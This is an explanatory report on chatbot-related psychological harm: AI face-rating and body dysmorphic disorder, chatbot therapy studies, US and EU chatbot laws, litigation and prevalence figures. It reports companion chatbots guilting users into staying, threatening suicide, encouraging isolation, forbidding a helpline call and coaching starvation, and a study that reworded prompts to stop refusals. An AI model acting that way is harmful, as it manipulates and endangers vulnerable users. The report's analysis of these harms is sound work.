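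In August 2026, The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* described services that compare two people's scores in real time and declare a winner, while viewers mock the loser in a live chat. The article reports concern in South Korea but names no Korean service, and it draws mainly on a British psychologist, Dawn Branley-Bell. She fears that a controlling partner could use a low score to put someone down, although nobody has documented such a case. In November, *У меня недостаточно хищный взгляд* ("My gaze isn't predatory enough"), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Кулецкая, 2026), noted the growing popularity of services that assess eyes, noses and jawlines. Its headline recalls the "hunter eye" surgery that Looksmaxxing GPT had recommended.

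### How one upload could lead to another

Clinicians suspect that these ratings reinforce the compulsive checking that is part of BDD. For example, a man convinced that his nose is crooked might photograph himself when the worry becomes hard to bear and ask a chatbot whether people would notice. If it says the nose looks normal, he feels better for perhaps an hour. Then he wonders whether the light was flattering, so he inspects his nose in the mirror, takes a sharper picture from the side and asks again.

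If the chatbot instead agrees that his nose is crooked, he is distressed rather than relieved, but he does much the same thing next. He looks more closely to see how bad it is. He may ask for a second opinion, hoping for a kinder one, or try a remedy and upload a new picture to see whether it worked. The reply may also mention his chin, which had not bothered him before.

Praise therefore does not end the cycle, because, like any reassurance, it brings only brief relief. Hemendinger told Hastings that she expects the person to need the chatbot more and more often for the same effect. A high score can also come with more to improve. Looksmaxxing GPT told a man it had rated at 6.75 to 7.25 that he was still "one or two upgrades away" from the next tier.

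The user's wording also influences the chatbot's verdict. Pikoos says that chatbots often "reflect back the person's experience". Someone who asks for the harshest possible criticism has told the model what kind of answer to write, and may then believe the answer is honest because it is cruel.

### What the number measures

Branley-Bell points out that a "4" from an AI sounds like the result of an analysis, while a person who calls someone unattractive seems to be giving an opinion. Pikoos adds that a chatbot seems to have nothing to gain from lying. But a model has no way to measure beauty, so it produces a number that is a plausible reply to the photograph and the request, based largely on pictures and captions from the web.

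In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with human opinion. They used 102 standardised photographs of faces that 2,513 people had already rated from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). They had GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 rate each face repeatedly, with no memory of earlier answers. All four models now have successors.

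| Rater | Average score | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | Not measured |
| GPT | 4.41 | 0.79 |
| Claude | 4.53 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Grok | 5.21 | 0.32 |

Every model gave higher scores than people did, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. None ever gave the lowest score, and only Grok ever gave the highest. Grandas and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, safety filters or the mix of faces in the training data may explain this, but they did not test these explanations.

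The last column shows the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between faces. The rest comes from chance differences between runs. By a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, two Grok ratings of the same photograph would typically differ by about a point, while GPT's and Claude's ratings would change in somewhat under a fifth of repeats. This gives a person caught in the cycle a reason to ask again, because another upload might produce a better score. Real selfies also vary in light and expression. Business Insider's reporter got a 5 from Looksmaxxing GPT for a picture without makeup, and the more flattering label "High-Tier Becky" for one with lipstick and better lighting.

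The scores still track human opinion to some extent. Averaged over several runs, the rankings from GPT, Claude and Gemini correlated at about 0.75 with the average human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.59 for a typical individual rater. A model can therefore predict roughly which of two faces strangers will prefer, but it is much worse at predicting how attractive they will find either one, which is what the user asked. Even a perfect prediction of the average opinion would have limited value, because earlier studies attribute only about 60 percent of the variation in such ratings to shared taste and the rest to individual taste.

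The models also scored some groups differently from human raters. People scored men's faces 0.65 points below women's, while the models' gap was about 0.1 to 0.2 points. All the models scored older faces lower, as people did. Gemini rated West Asian faces 0.7 points below white ones, though the set included only about ten West Asian faces. The human raters were mostly young women, so their average isn't a neutral standard either.

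The ratios and angles that some apps report may be no sounder than a bare score, though they look more scientific. Grandas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which four models assessed facial features and proportions on 15 artificial faces. The models' reliability was inconsistent compared with surgeons and manual measurements.

All five researchers work for QOVES, a company that sells personalised beauty advice and might benefit if people trusted general-purpose chatbots less. They registered their plan in advance and used public photographs, so others can check the main result. They also speculate that specialised rating websites may use the scale more like people do, a claim that deserves more caution given their employer.

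Their prompt was neutral, so we can't infer from the generous scores what happens when someone asks for brutal honesty. In pilot runs, some models refused to rate faces, warning that it could be harmful. To prevent refusals, the researchers added two sentences that described the task as psychological rating and asked for only a number. Claude then refused 10 of 612 requests and the other models refused none. Anyone who builds a custom chatbot can add such instructions.

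Developers could drop the scores and keep the suggestions about makeup and teeth that Drew valued. A number would have added little to them. An assistant can explain how whitening works or which haircuts suit curly hair without judging the face in the photograph. Some adults would still want a score and resent being refused one, but they would probably lose little, since the number is too high and may change on the next attempt. Even practical suggestions could reinforce the cycle in someone with BDD, so an assistant should also detect when a user repeatedly sends pictures of the same feature, such as their nose.

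### What studies of mirrors, selfies and filters add

The case that ratings harm people with BDD depends on clinicians' reports, journalism and what is known about the illness. According to The Korea Times, no research directly shows that AI beauty ratings cause harmful behaviour such as severe dieting. Older research on looking at oneself provides only some of the missing evidence.

The research on checking applies best to these chatbots. *Exploring the Links Between Body Dysmorphic Concerns and Acceptance of Cosmetic Surgery* notes that people with strong concerns about their appearance may repeatedly check mirrors and compare themselves with others even without a diagnosis. If chatbot ratings reinforce checking, they may therefore have a milder effect on people outside the roughly 2 percent who have BDD. Selfie-editing apps are also comparable, since they encourage users to examine their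 faces "forensically" for things to correct, according to the University of Newcastle's *Perfect bodies and perfect lives*.

Filters are a weaker comparison. *Exploring Snapchat Dysmorphia, Body Dysmorphic Disorder Symptoms, and Body Trust in Patients* studied people seeking aesthetic procedures and measured "Snapchat dysmorphia", the wish to look like one's own filtered pictures. Their motives and the type of treatment they wanted explained 44 percent of the variation in BDD symptoms, and adding Snapchat dysmorphia raised this only to 47 percent. A correlation also cannot show whether filters worsen BDD or people with BDD are drawn to filters.

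A study described in the Royal Society's *When beauty filters reality* (2024) found that filters made almost everyone look more attractive to raters and made nobody look less attractive. Models rank faces much as people do, so a chatbot will probably score a filtered selfie higher than the original. A user who uploads both would then see how much lower their unedited face scored.

Unlike a mirror or a filter, a chatbot gives a verdict in words, answers follow-up questions and can suggest surgery. Asking it is more like asking a relative for reassurance, except that the user may believe the chatbot is impartial. Nobody knows whether this belief makes its reassurance last longer or its criticism hurt more.

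It is also unclear whether these users would be better off without a chatbot. Some would otherwise post their faces in forums where strangers harshly criticize them, and a flattering assistant may be less harmful. A trial that randomly gave harsh ratings to people with BDD would be hard to justify. Researchers could more ethically recruit people who already upload selfies to chatbots, ask half of them to stop for a few weeks, and compare the two groups' anxiety and time spent checking their appearance.

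### Language models in treatment

Treatment for BDD tries to break the same cycle. In exposure and response prevention, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, patients deliberately enter situations they fear and refrain from their usual compulsions. They follow a list of tasks ranked from easiest to hardest, called an exposure hierarchy, which might start with buying milk without concealer and work up to dinner with friends under bright lights without checking a mirror. Writing a good hierarchy takes time and expertise, and few clinicians have the training to do it for BDD.

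Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, tested whether GPT-5 could draft these lists. They wrote 72 descriptions of invented patients, varying the age, gender, body part, insight into the illness and amount of detail. GPT-5 produced a complete ten-step list for 69 of them. Specialists wrote their own lists for 18 of the patients, and three other experts rated all the lists without knowing where they came from.

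The experts gave ChatGPT's lists an average of 4.66 out of 5 for overall quality and 4.90 for safety. Their ratings of ChatGPT's lists and the specialists' lists differed significantly only on how varied the tasks were. When the researchers later showed the experts matched pairs and asked which list was the AI's, the experts were right 31.5 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so they tended to mistake ChatGPT's work for a specialist's.

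Both ChatGPT's and the specialists' lists were less safe for patients with no insight. Of the experts' 43 written comments, 30 were about tasks that were too hard or too easy for their place on the list, and a disproportionate share of these criticisms were about ChatGPT's lists. A patient who meets an overwhelming task too early may give up. A therapist can reorder the steps before the patient sees them, but a patient working alone with ChatGPT has nobody to do that. The study did not test real patients or unsupervised use.

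Other researchers have built chatbots to improve how people feel about their bodies. Zhang, Zayed and colleagues describe two earlier scripted ones in *Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*. One, KIT, led users through a decision tree of information and coping strategies. The other, tested in a randomised trial, aimed to protect adolescents from the effects of social media. Users liked both, and their body image concerns eased slightly.

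Zhang, Zayed and colleagues then built TrueBalance on GPT-4o. They gave it material on eating disorders and instructed it to help users notice and reframe negative thoughts, as a cognitive behavioural therapist would. Users first answered a questionnaire about their body image so that the chatbot could adapt its replies. Fifteen adults aged 22 to 30 used it at home for a week and exchanged 933 messages with it. In interviews afterwards, they described it as available, non-judgmental and helpful for self-reflection, but keeping them engaged was difficult.

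The study had no comparison group and was not designed to measure whether TrueBalance works. It also excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, and most participants had no serious worries about their bodies. Still, TrueBalance offers a different model for an appearance chatbot. It asked users about their thoughts through text, so it could discuss someone's dislike of her nose without giving an opinion of it.

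## How laws and courts treat psychological injury without a death

Most American chatbot laws followed the suicides of teenagers, and they deal with suicide first. California named one of its laws after Adam Raine, who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice. These laws may do little for a user whose companion chatbot turns her against her friends, or who asks for a starvation diet and gets one. How much they protect her depends largely on her age and where she lives.

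### The 2025 laws in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers. Replika and Ani fit the definition. ChatGPT probably does too, since people also use it for company, but no court has ruled on that.

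Operators must have a protocol that stops the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind that user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. The law does not mention eating disorders, manipulation or emotional dependence. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the app more, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law includes neither restriction. Legislators also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result.

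A companion as jealous as Ani would therefore break no rule in SB 243. The earlier message in which a Character.AI boyfriend threatened to kill himself if a woman left him might break one, because it was suicide content and the law does not specify whose suicide it means. A 1,000-calorie meal plan would be covered only if a court treated severe restriction as self-harm, which the law does not define.

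New York's law from the same year defines a companion more narrowly. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers only systems that remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for research or efficiency, which gives OpenAI a better argument than it has in California. The main duty, in New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025), is to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help.

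New York defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to die. This definition fits cutting but fits anorexia poorly, because a woman who starves herself to become thin usually doesn't see that as self-injury.

### Laws that name eating disorders and manipulation

Some of the laws that states passed in 2026 go much further. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires operators to have reasonable methods for identifying "self-harm, including eating disorders" in users of any age and to refer those users to crisis resources. It also requires measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, but a chatbot could still explain what bulimia is or talk to someone about her recovery. *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips,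 incorrectly describes the law as banning discussion of eating disorders.

For minors, Washington also requires reasonable measures against a list of manipulative techniques, including simulating guilt or loneliness when a user wants to end a conversation or delete an account, trying to isolate the user from family or friends, and asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. Several of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded in companion apps would qualify if the user were a minor. "By the way I took a selfie today" might not, because it arouses curiosity instead of guilt.

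New York's governor signed a second law on October 28, 2026, which also takes effect in January. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" features for minors, including emotional appeals, flattery, encouragement to isolate oneself or avoid professional help, and output that promotes or facilitates disordered eating. The anorexia coach on Character.AI that told a supposed 16-year-old to eat alone in her room would violate several of these prohibitions.

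Tessa's advice is a harder case, because the law does not define disordered eating. Whether ordinary dieting advice "facilitates" it may depend on what the chatbot knows about the user, but another provision bars a chatbot from using health information that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl mentions her anorexia on Monday and asks for a diet on Wednesday, the chatbot is not allowed to take the anorexia into account.

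The law also prohibits unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to her prompt. Clinicians recommended questions much like these when a patient asks whether butter is allowed or whether her nose looks crooked. Legislators presumably wanted to stop companion chatbots from fostering attachment, but I doubt they meant to stop an assistant from asking a frightened teenager how she is feeling.

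None of these laws mentions body dysmorphic disorder. New York's ban on output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion might apply when a chatbot scores a teenager's face, though a developer could argue that a numerical score is analysis rather than opinion.

| Law | In force | A companion jealous of the user's friends | A severely restrictive diet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 2026 | No rule against it | Not mentioned |
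| New York, 2025 law | 2025 | No rule against it | Not mentioned |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Reasonable measures required for minors | Measures required for all users if the plan counts as encouraging self-harm |
| New York, S. 9051-B | January 2027 | Emotional appeals and encouraging isolation banned for minors | Banned for minors if it promotes or facilitates disordered eating |

California added to its chatbot rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. It also addresses emotional manipulation of minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or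 give all users, including adults, the protections meant for minors.

These laws otherwise do very little for adults with possessive companions. The two Character.AI users who described possessive companions to Chen and Hiniker were both 21.

### Why the states concentrated on children

Part of the explanation is an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025 against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that an executive order can't override state law the way an act of Congress can. SB 243 and the other state laws therefore remain valid unless a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them.

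Several states turned their attention to minors because the order makes an exception for child safety, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). But the exception limits what the administration may propose when it asks Congress to override state laws, and does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a children's law.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. One proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require break reminders for minors and block states from regulating the same matters. It could replace Washington State's detailed list with a break reminder every three hours, depending on how courts read "the same matters".

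### How Virginia's commission defines the harm

Legislators in Virginia had considered two chatbot bills and sent them to JCOTS for study. Its report defines emotional and relational harms as negative outcomes of interactions between people and chatbots that affect "psychological states, emotional conditions, and social lives". It lists six:

- delusional spirals
- emotional dependency or addiction
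- the displacement of human relationships, or learning bad social habits
- emotional manipulation or exploitation
- encouragement of violence against oneself or others
- abuse or trauma

Possessive companions fit at least two categories on this list. Manipulation includes making it hard to leave a conversation and coaxing users into purchases. Abuse includes controlling behaviour and invented infidelity, both of which Zhang and colleagues found in Replika users' screenshots. A diet plan doesn't clearly fit any of the six categories, because it need not isolate or frighten anyone, and the person who follows it may be pleased with it. One of the Virginia bills addressed eating disorders by banning companions for minors if the companions were capable of encouraging such disorders.

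The definition is useful for deciding what to study, but it would make a poor legal test by itself, since a sad film also affects people's emotional condition. The other Virginia bill had a much higher threshold. Companies would have to report only deaths, suicide attempts, severe injuries and psychiatric emergencies, so their reports would not include a teenager who gradually stopped seeing her friends.

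JCOTS also rejects the distinction between companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants, on which many of the state laws depend. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, describes companion chatbots as systems marketed specifically for emotional support or simulated relationships. JCOTS argues that marketing is a poor guide because people also form attachments to general-purpose assistants. It would regulate design features such as sycophancy and obstacles to leaving, whatever the product is called. This would cover the case of the student who received messages from ChatGPT expressing worry that he would stop talking to it.

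### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act applies to both adults and children. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The provider does not have to intend the harm.

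The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published the same month, count psychological harm as harm under the Article, alongside physical and financial harm. One example they give is a companion app that fosters addiction-like attachment. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is. The guidelines do not bind courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Article differently.

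A single "You're leaving already?" would fall far short of significant harm, because it only prolongs a chat by a minute. A companion that pleaded every night with a depressed user until he stopped seeing friends would be a much stronger case. Regulators would still need evidence that he would have decided differently without the pleading, and the same question makes J.F.'s decline so hard to attribute to a chatbot.

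The ban on manipulation fits diet plans less well, because an assistant that gives a user the 1,000-calorie plan they asked for hasn't obviously manipulated them. Article 5 also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and a severe eating disorder might count as a disability. But "exploiting" seems to require more than giving an ill person the same answer anyone else would get. The Character.AI boyfriend that forbade a user to call a helpline comes closer to exploitation, because it used her trust to keep her from treatment.

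### What regulators did about Replika and its competitors

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing the data, had given users inadequate information about it and had failed to verify ages.

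This is one of the few cases in which a regulator has punished a companion app, and Luka's offence was its handling of data. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had made anyone jealous, dependent or ill, which made the case easier to win. But a company could correct every violation the authority found and still offer adults a companion that begs them to stay.

In the United States, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluate safety and limit harm to children. Such orders are a way to gather information, not allegations of lawbreaking. JCOTS's review of investigations, published almost a year later, records the orders but no findings or penalties. The FTC did not send an order to Luka, the maker of Replika, although campaigners had asked it to investigate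 Replika in January 2025.

The FTC can act against practices that are unfair because they cause substantial injury, but under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact is not ordinarily enough. This limit does not apply to the campaigners' claims that Replika's advertising was deceptive.

### Suing when the victim is alive

People who believe a chatbot has injured them can also sue. In a product liability claim, they argue that the product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning. For negligence, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care and caused damage by breaching it. Under consumer protection laws, they usually argue that the company deceived customers or treated them unfairly.

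The Texas suit over J.F. might have tested some of these theories, but it ended in a settlement. The most informative ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a 14-year-old who died. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the alleged defects lay in the app's design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the model's output was protected speech. The case later settled too, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

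That distinction helps plaintiffs who sue over a missing age check or an app that ignores a request to stop, but a diet plan looks more like an idea. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. OpenAI could cite this case if someone sued over a meal plan. The plaintiff's best reply would be that, unlike the publisher, OpenAI made the model that composed the plan for one particular user, and could have trained it to refuse.

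Users harmed by a possessive companion face a different problem, because courts have long been wary of claims for emotional distress alone. In *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), a man had secretly filmed himself having sex with a woman and shown the tape to friends. The Texas Supreme Court held that people have no general duty to avoid negligently inflicting emotional distress, and overturned the damages she had won for negligence. Other states allow more of these claims, but often require a physical impact, serious distress or a special relationship between the parties. A claim that the company inflicted distress intentionally requires outrageous conduct, and Conway dismissed that claim even in a case about a child's death.

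The woman who was frightened by her companion's suicide threat would probably recover nothing in Texas, even if her fear was sincere. Someone who damaged her heart by following a chatbot's diet would not face this obstacle, because she would have a bodily injury, but she would still have to prove that the diet caused it. If she was already ill, the company would argue that she would have starved herself anyway, and her chat history might support that argument.

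Some of the new laws reduce these difficulties. SB 243 lets a person who shows that a violation injured her claim $1,000 per violation, even if her actual losses were smaller. Private individuals can also sue under Washington's law, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, but they must do so through the state's consumer protection act, which compensates injury to "business or property". Washington's Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that this phrase excludes personal injury. A teenager might therefore recover the money she spent to placate a jealous companion but receive no compensation for her anxiety.

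Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, will make the law there more favourable to such claims. It treats software as a product and counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as an injury. A worsened eating disorder would meet that standard, but unhappiness about a companion's jealousy probably would not.

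State governments can avoid much of the argument about individual injury by suing under consumer protection law. Eight states sued OpenAI this way in their own courts in October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, including by giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different ages and that no system can be perfect. To show deception, the states mainly need to compare what OpenAI told the public with what ChatGPT did.

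Social media cases suggest that this can work. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict for New Mexico against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Pennsylvania's medical board took another approach, suing Character.AI over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a psychiatrist. The claim is practising medicine without a licence, which does not require an injured patient.

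### Objections to the new rules

Critics of New York's law say that companies cannot tell what it prohibits. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a chatbot tells a teenager that a good essay is good, the company may not know whether that is fair praise or unlawful flattery. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might make its chatbot cold to all teenagers or exclude them.

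The attorney general can issue regulations that clarify the terms, but companies have only two months between the law's signing and the date it takes effect. Washington's law is more precise. It prohibits "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", which still allows an honest compliment. But because the law says "designed", a company can argue that it never designed the behaviour and that the model picked it up in training.

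Free speech is a more serious objection in the United States. JCOTS notes that courts may treat chatbot output as speech, and that the First Amendment also protects people's right to hear it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied on studies showing a correlation between games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof of a direct causal link. JCOTS concedes there is little evidence of general causal links between chatbot design and emotional harm, so a state defending its chatbot law could face the same difficulty.

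JCOTS's approach is to regulate design features instead of content. This works for streaks, notifications and hidden exit buttons, but less well for a companion's pleas. A chatbot's design includes the words it produces, so a rule against simulated guilt is hard to describe without mentioning what the chatbot writes. States have a stronger legal case for regulating words that are part of a sale, such as a companion's request for money to keep a relationship going, because courts don't protect misleading commercial speech.

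Civil-liberties groups also worry that age checks may force adults to prove their age before a private conversation about their marriage or their weight. New York requires operators to establish that users are adults before giving them features that are unsafe for minors, and a user's own statement that she is over 18 is not enough. The law partly addresses the privacy concern by requiring operators to delete the information immediately and to offer a method that preserves anonymity or needs no government ID. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but that ruling concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children, and most conversations with a companion chatbot don't contain such material.

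The industry has opposed regulation less than one might expect. OpenAI supported Adam's Law and has said that rules should apply to every company. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are also seeking exemptions for some of their key products. Small developers may reasonably complain that audits and age checks are harder for them to afford than for Google. An exemption for a large general-purpose assistant is harder to justify, because many people use these assistants as companions.

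Several of the options JCOTS recommends apply to everyone, so they need no age checks. It suggests limiting sycophancy in the default model and making it no harder to leave than to stay. Adults who wanted a more intimate companion could create an account and choose one.

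## How common the harm is, and why it matters when nobody dies

Legislators in Washington and New York wrote rules on manipulative companions and self-starvation without knowing how many people chatbots had injured in these ways, and the number is still unknown. Surveys show how many people use chatbots in ways that could expose them to such harm, and a few studies compare the well-being of different kinds of users, but neither shows how many users are worse off because of a chatbot.

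### How many people are exposed

In the summer of 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). But *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) notes that 14 of the 16 national samples were non-random online samples, so the percentages may not hold for all young people in those countries.

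In an earlier American survey, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), 72 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried a companion at least once, but only about a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance or emotional support, which is close to Gallup's figure. Many of the other users were probably just curious.

About a third of the teenagers who had used companions said that one had made them uncomfortable, or roughly a quarter of all American teenagers. The Express Tribune (2025) adds that such incidents were infrequent. Asking about discomfort is a poor way to measure harm, because the answers cover everything from a clumsy joke to a sexual threat and miss harm that the user welcomes, as a girl might if she asked for a starvation diet and got one.

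NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot. It also describes a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which nearly two-thirds of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. Much of this use is mild. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so scared of a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" Most schoolchildren get over this kind of reassurance seeking within a week.

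Twenty-seven percent of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University. In the center's survey of 1,000 of these users, 31 percent called their chatbot a friend.

Many more people ask for advice about the relationships they already have. Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) relays a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper. Nearly half of the life-advice chats concern relationships and other problems between people, which is about 7 percent of all ChatGPT conversations. Most of that advice may be good. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships, but that rate may not apply to ChatGPT.

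### What 0.15 percent amounts to

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week may be too attached to it, and that about 0.03 percent of messages show signs of this. The signs include an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

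ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure for attachment meant about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, which is the basis for the headline of TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users by June 2026, so the number for attachment is probably higher now if the percentage has held. But a weekly percentage can't be applied directly to monthly users, because the monthly total includes people who hardly use the product.

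Some of the 1.2 million people may not be injured, and some injured people may be missing from the count. OpenAI warns that software looking for something this rare will raise some false alarms if it is to catch a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the error rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users are truly over-attached, and that the software catches 600,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.075 percent of everyone else, that adds about 600,000 people. The total is still 1.2 million, but half of the people in it have no problem, and 200,000 people who do have one are missing.

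Even a correct flag shows only a sign of attachment in a conversation. A widower who tells ChatGPT that it is his closest friend may be better off than with nobody to talk to. The software may also flag the same man every week, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total. OpenAI gave no percentage for eating disorders, so nobody outside the company can do even this rough calculation for diet advice.

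### How companion users and heavy users fare

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, some personal and some not. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

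The finding about heavy use comes from a randomised trial, which makes it sound stronger than it is. The researchers assigned the type of chat, but participants decided how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. Someone who became lonelier that month for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

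*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 percent described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used it about as intensively for other main reasons. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners. It was wider among those who used chatbots more intensively or were more willing to confide in them.

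That gap depends a lot on what the researchers held constant. It was less than half as large in a model that controlled for people's number of close friends and relatives but not for how intensively they used chatbots. In the survey data, more intensive use went with higher well-being among users as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy chatbot use is bad for everyone.

Another problem with the measure is that half of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, social support and belonging. Lonely people therefore score low almost by definition, and they are also likely to use an AI companion. Some gap would probably have appeared even if companions had no effect on anyone.

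Evidence of addiction is weaker. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between people and companions from 248,830 posts on seven Reddit forums. The model classified each companion by role, such as friend, soulmate or coach, and checked what users wrote for six signs of behavioural addiction. Using the companion to change one's mood was the most common sign with romantic partners, at 38 percent. Disruption of the user's life was more typical of coaches (25 percent) and guardians (19 percent), which mostly offered practical help.

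If that last result is right, it is a reason not to worry only about AI girlfriends. But the model applied the signs very generously. One user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The model counted this as two signs of addiction, though a text from a new boyfriend could have had the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues call the signs inferences from posts, not diagnoses.

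The same studies also contain evidence of benefits. Many of the Character.AI users described emotional support, better moods and less loneliness, while others described dependence and withdrawal from people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term. In one of the Reddit posts, a user with an eating disorder said a chatbot companion named Eleanor had encouraged them to eat and keep taking their medication.

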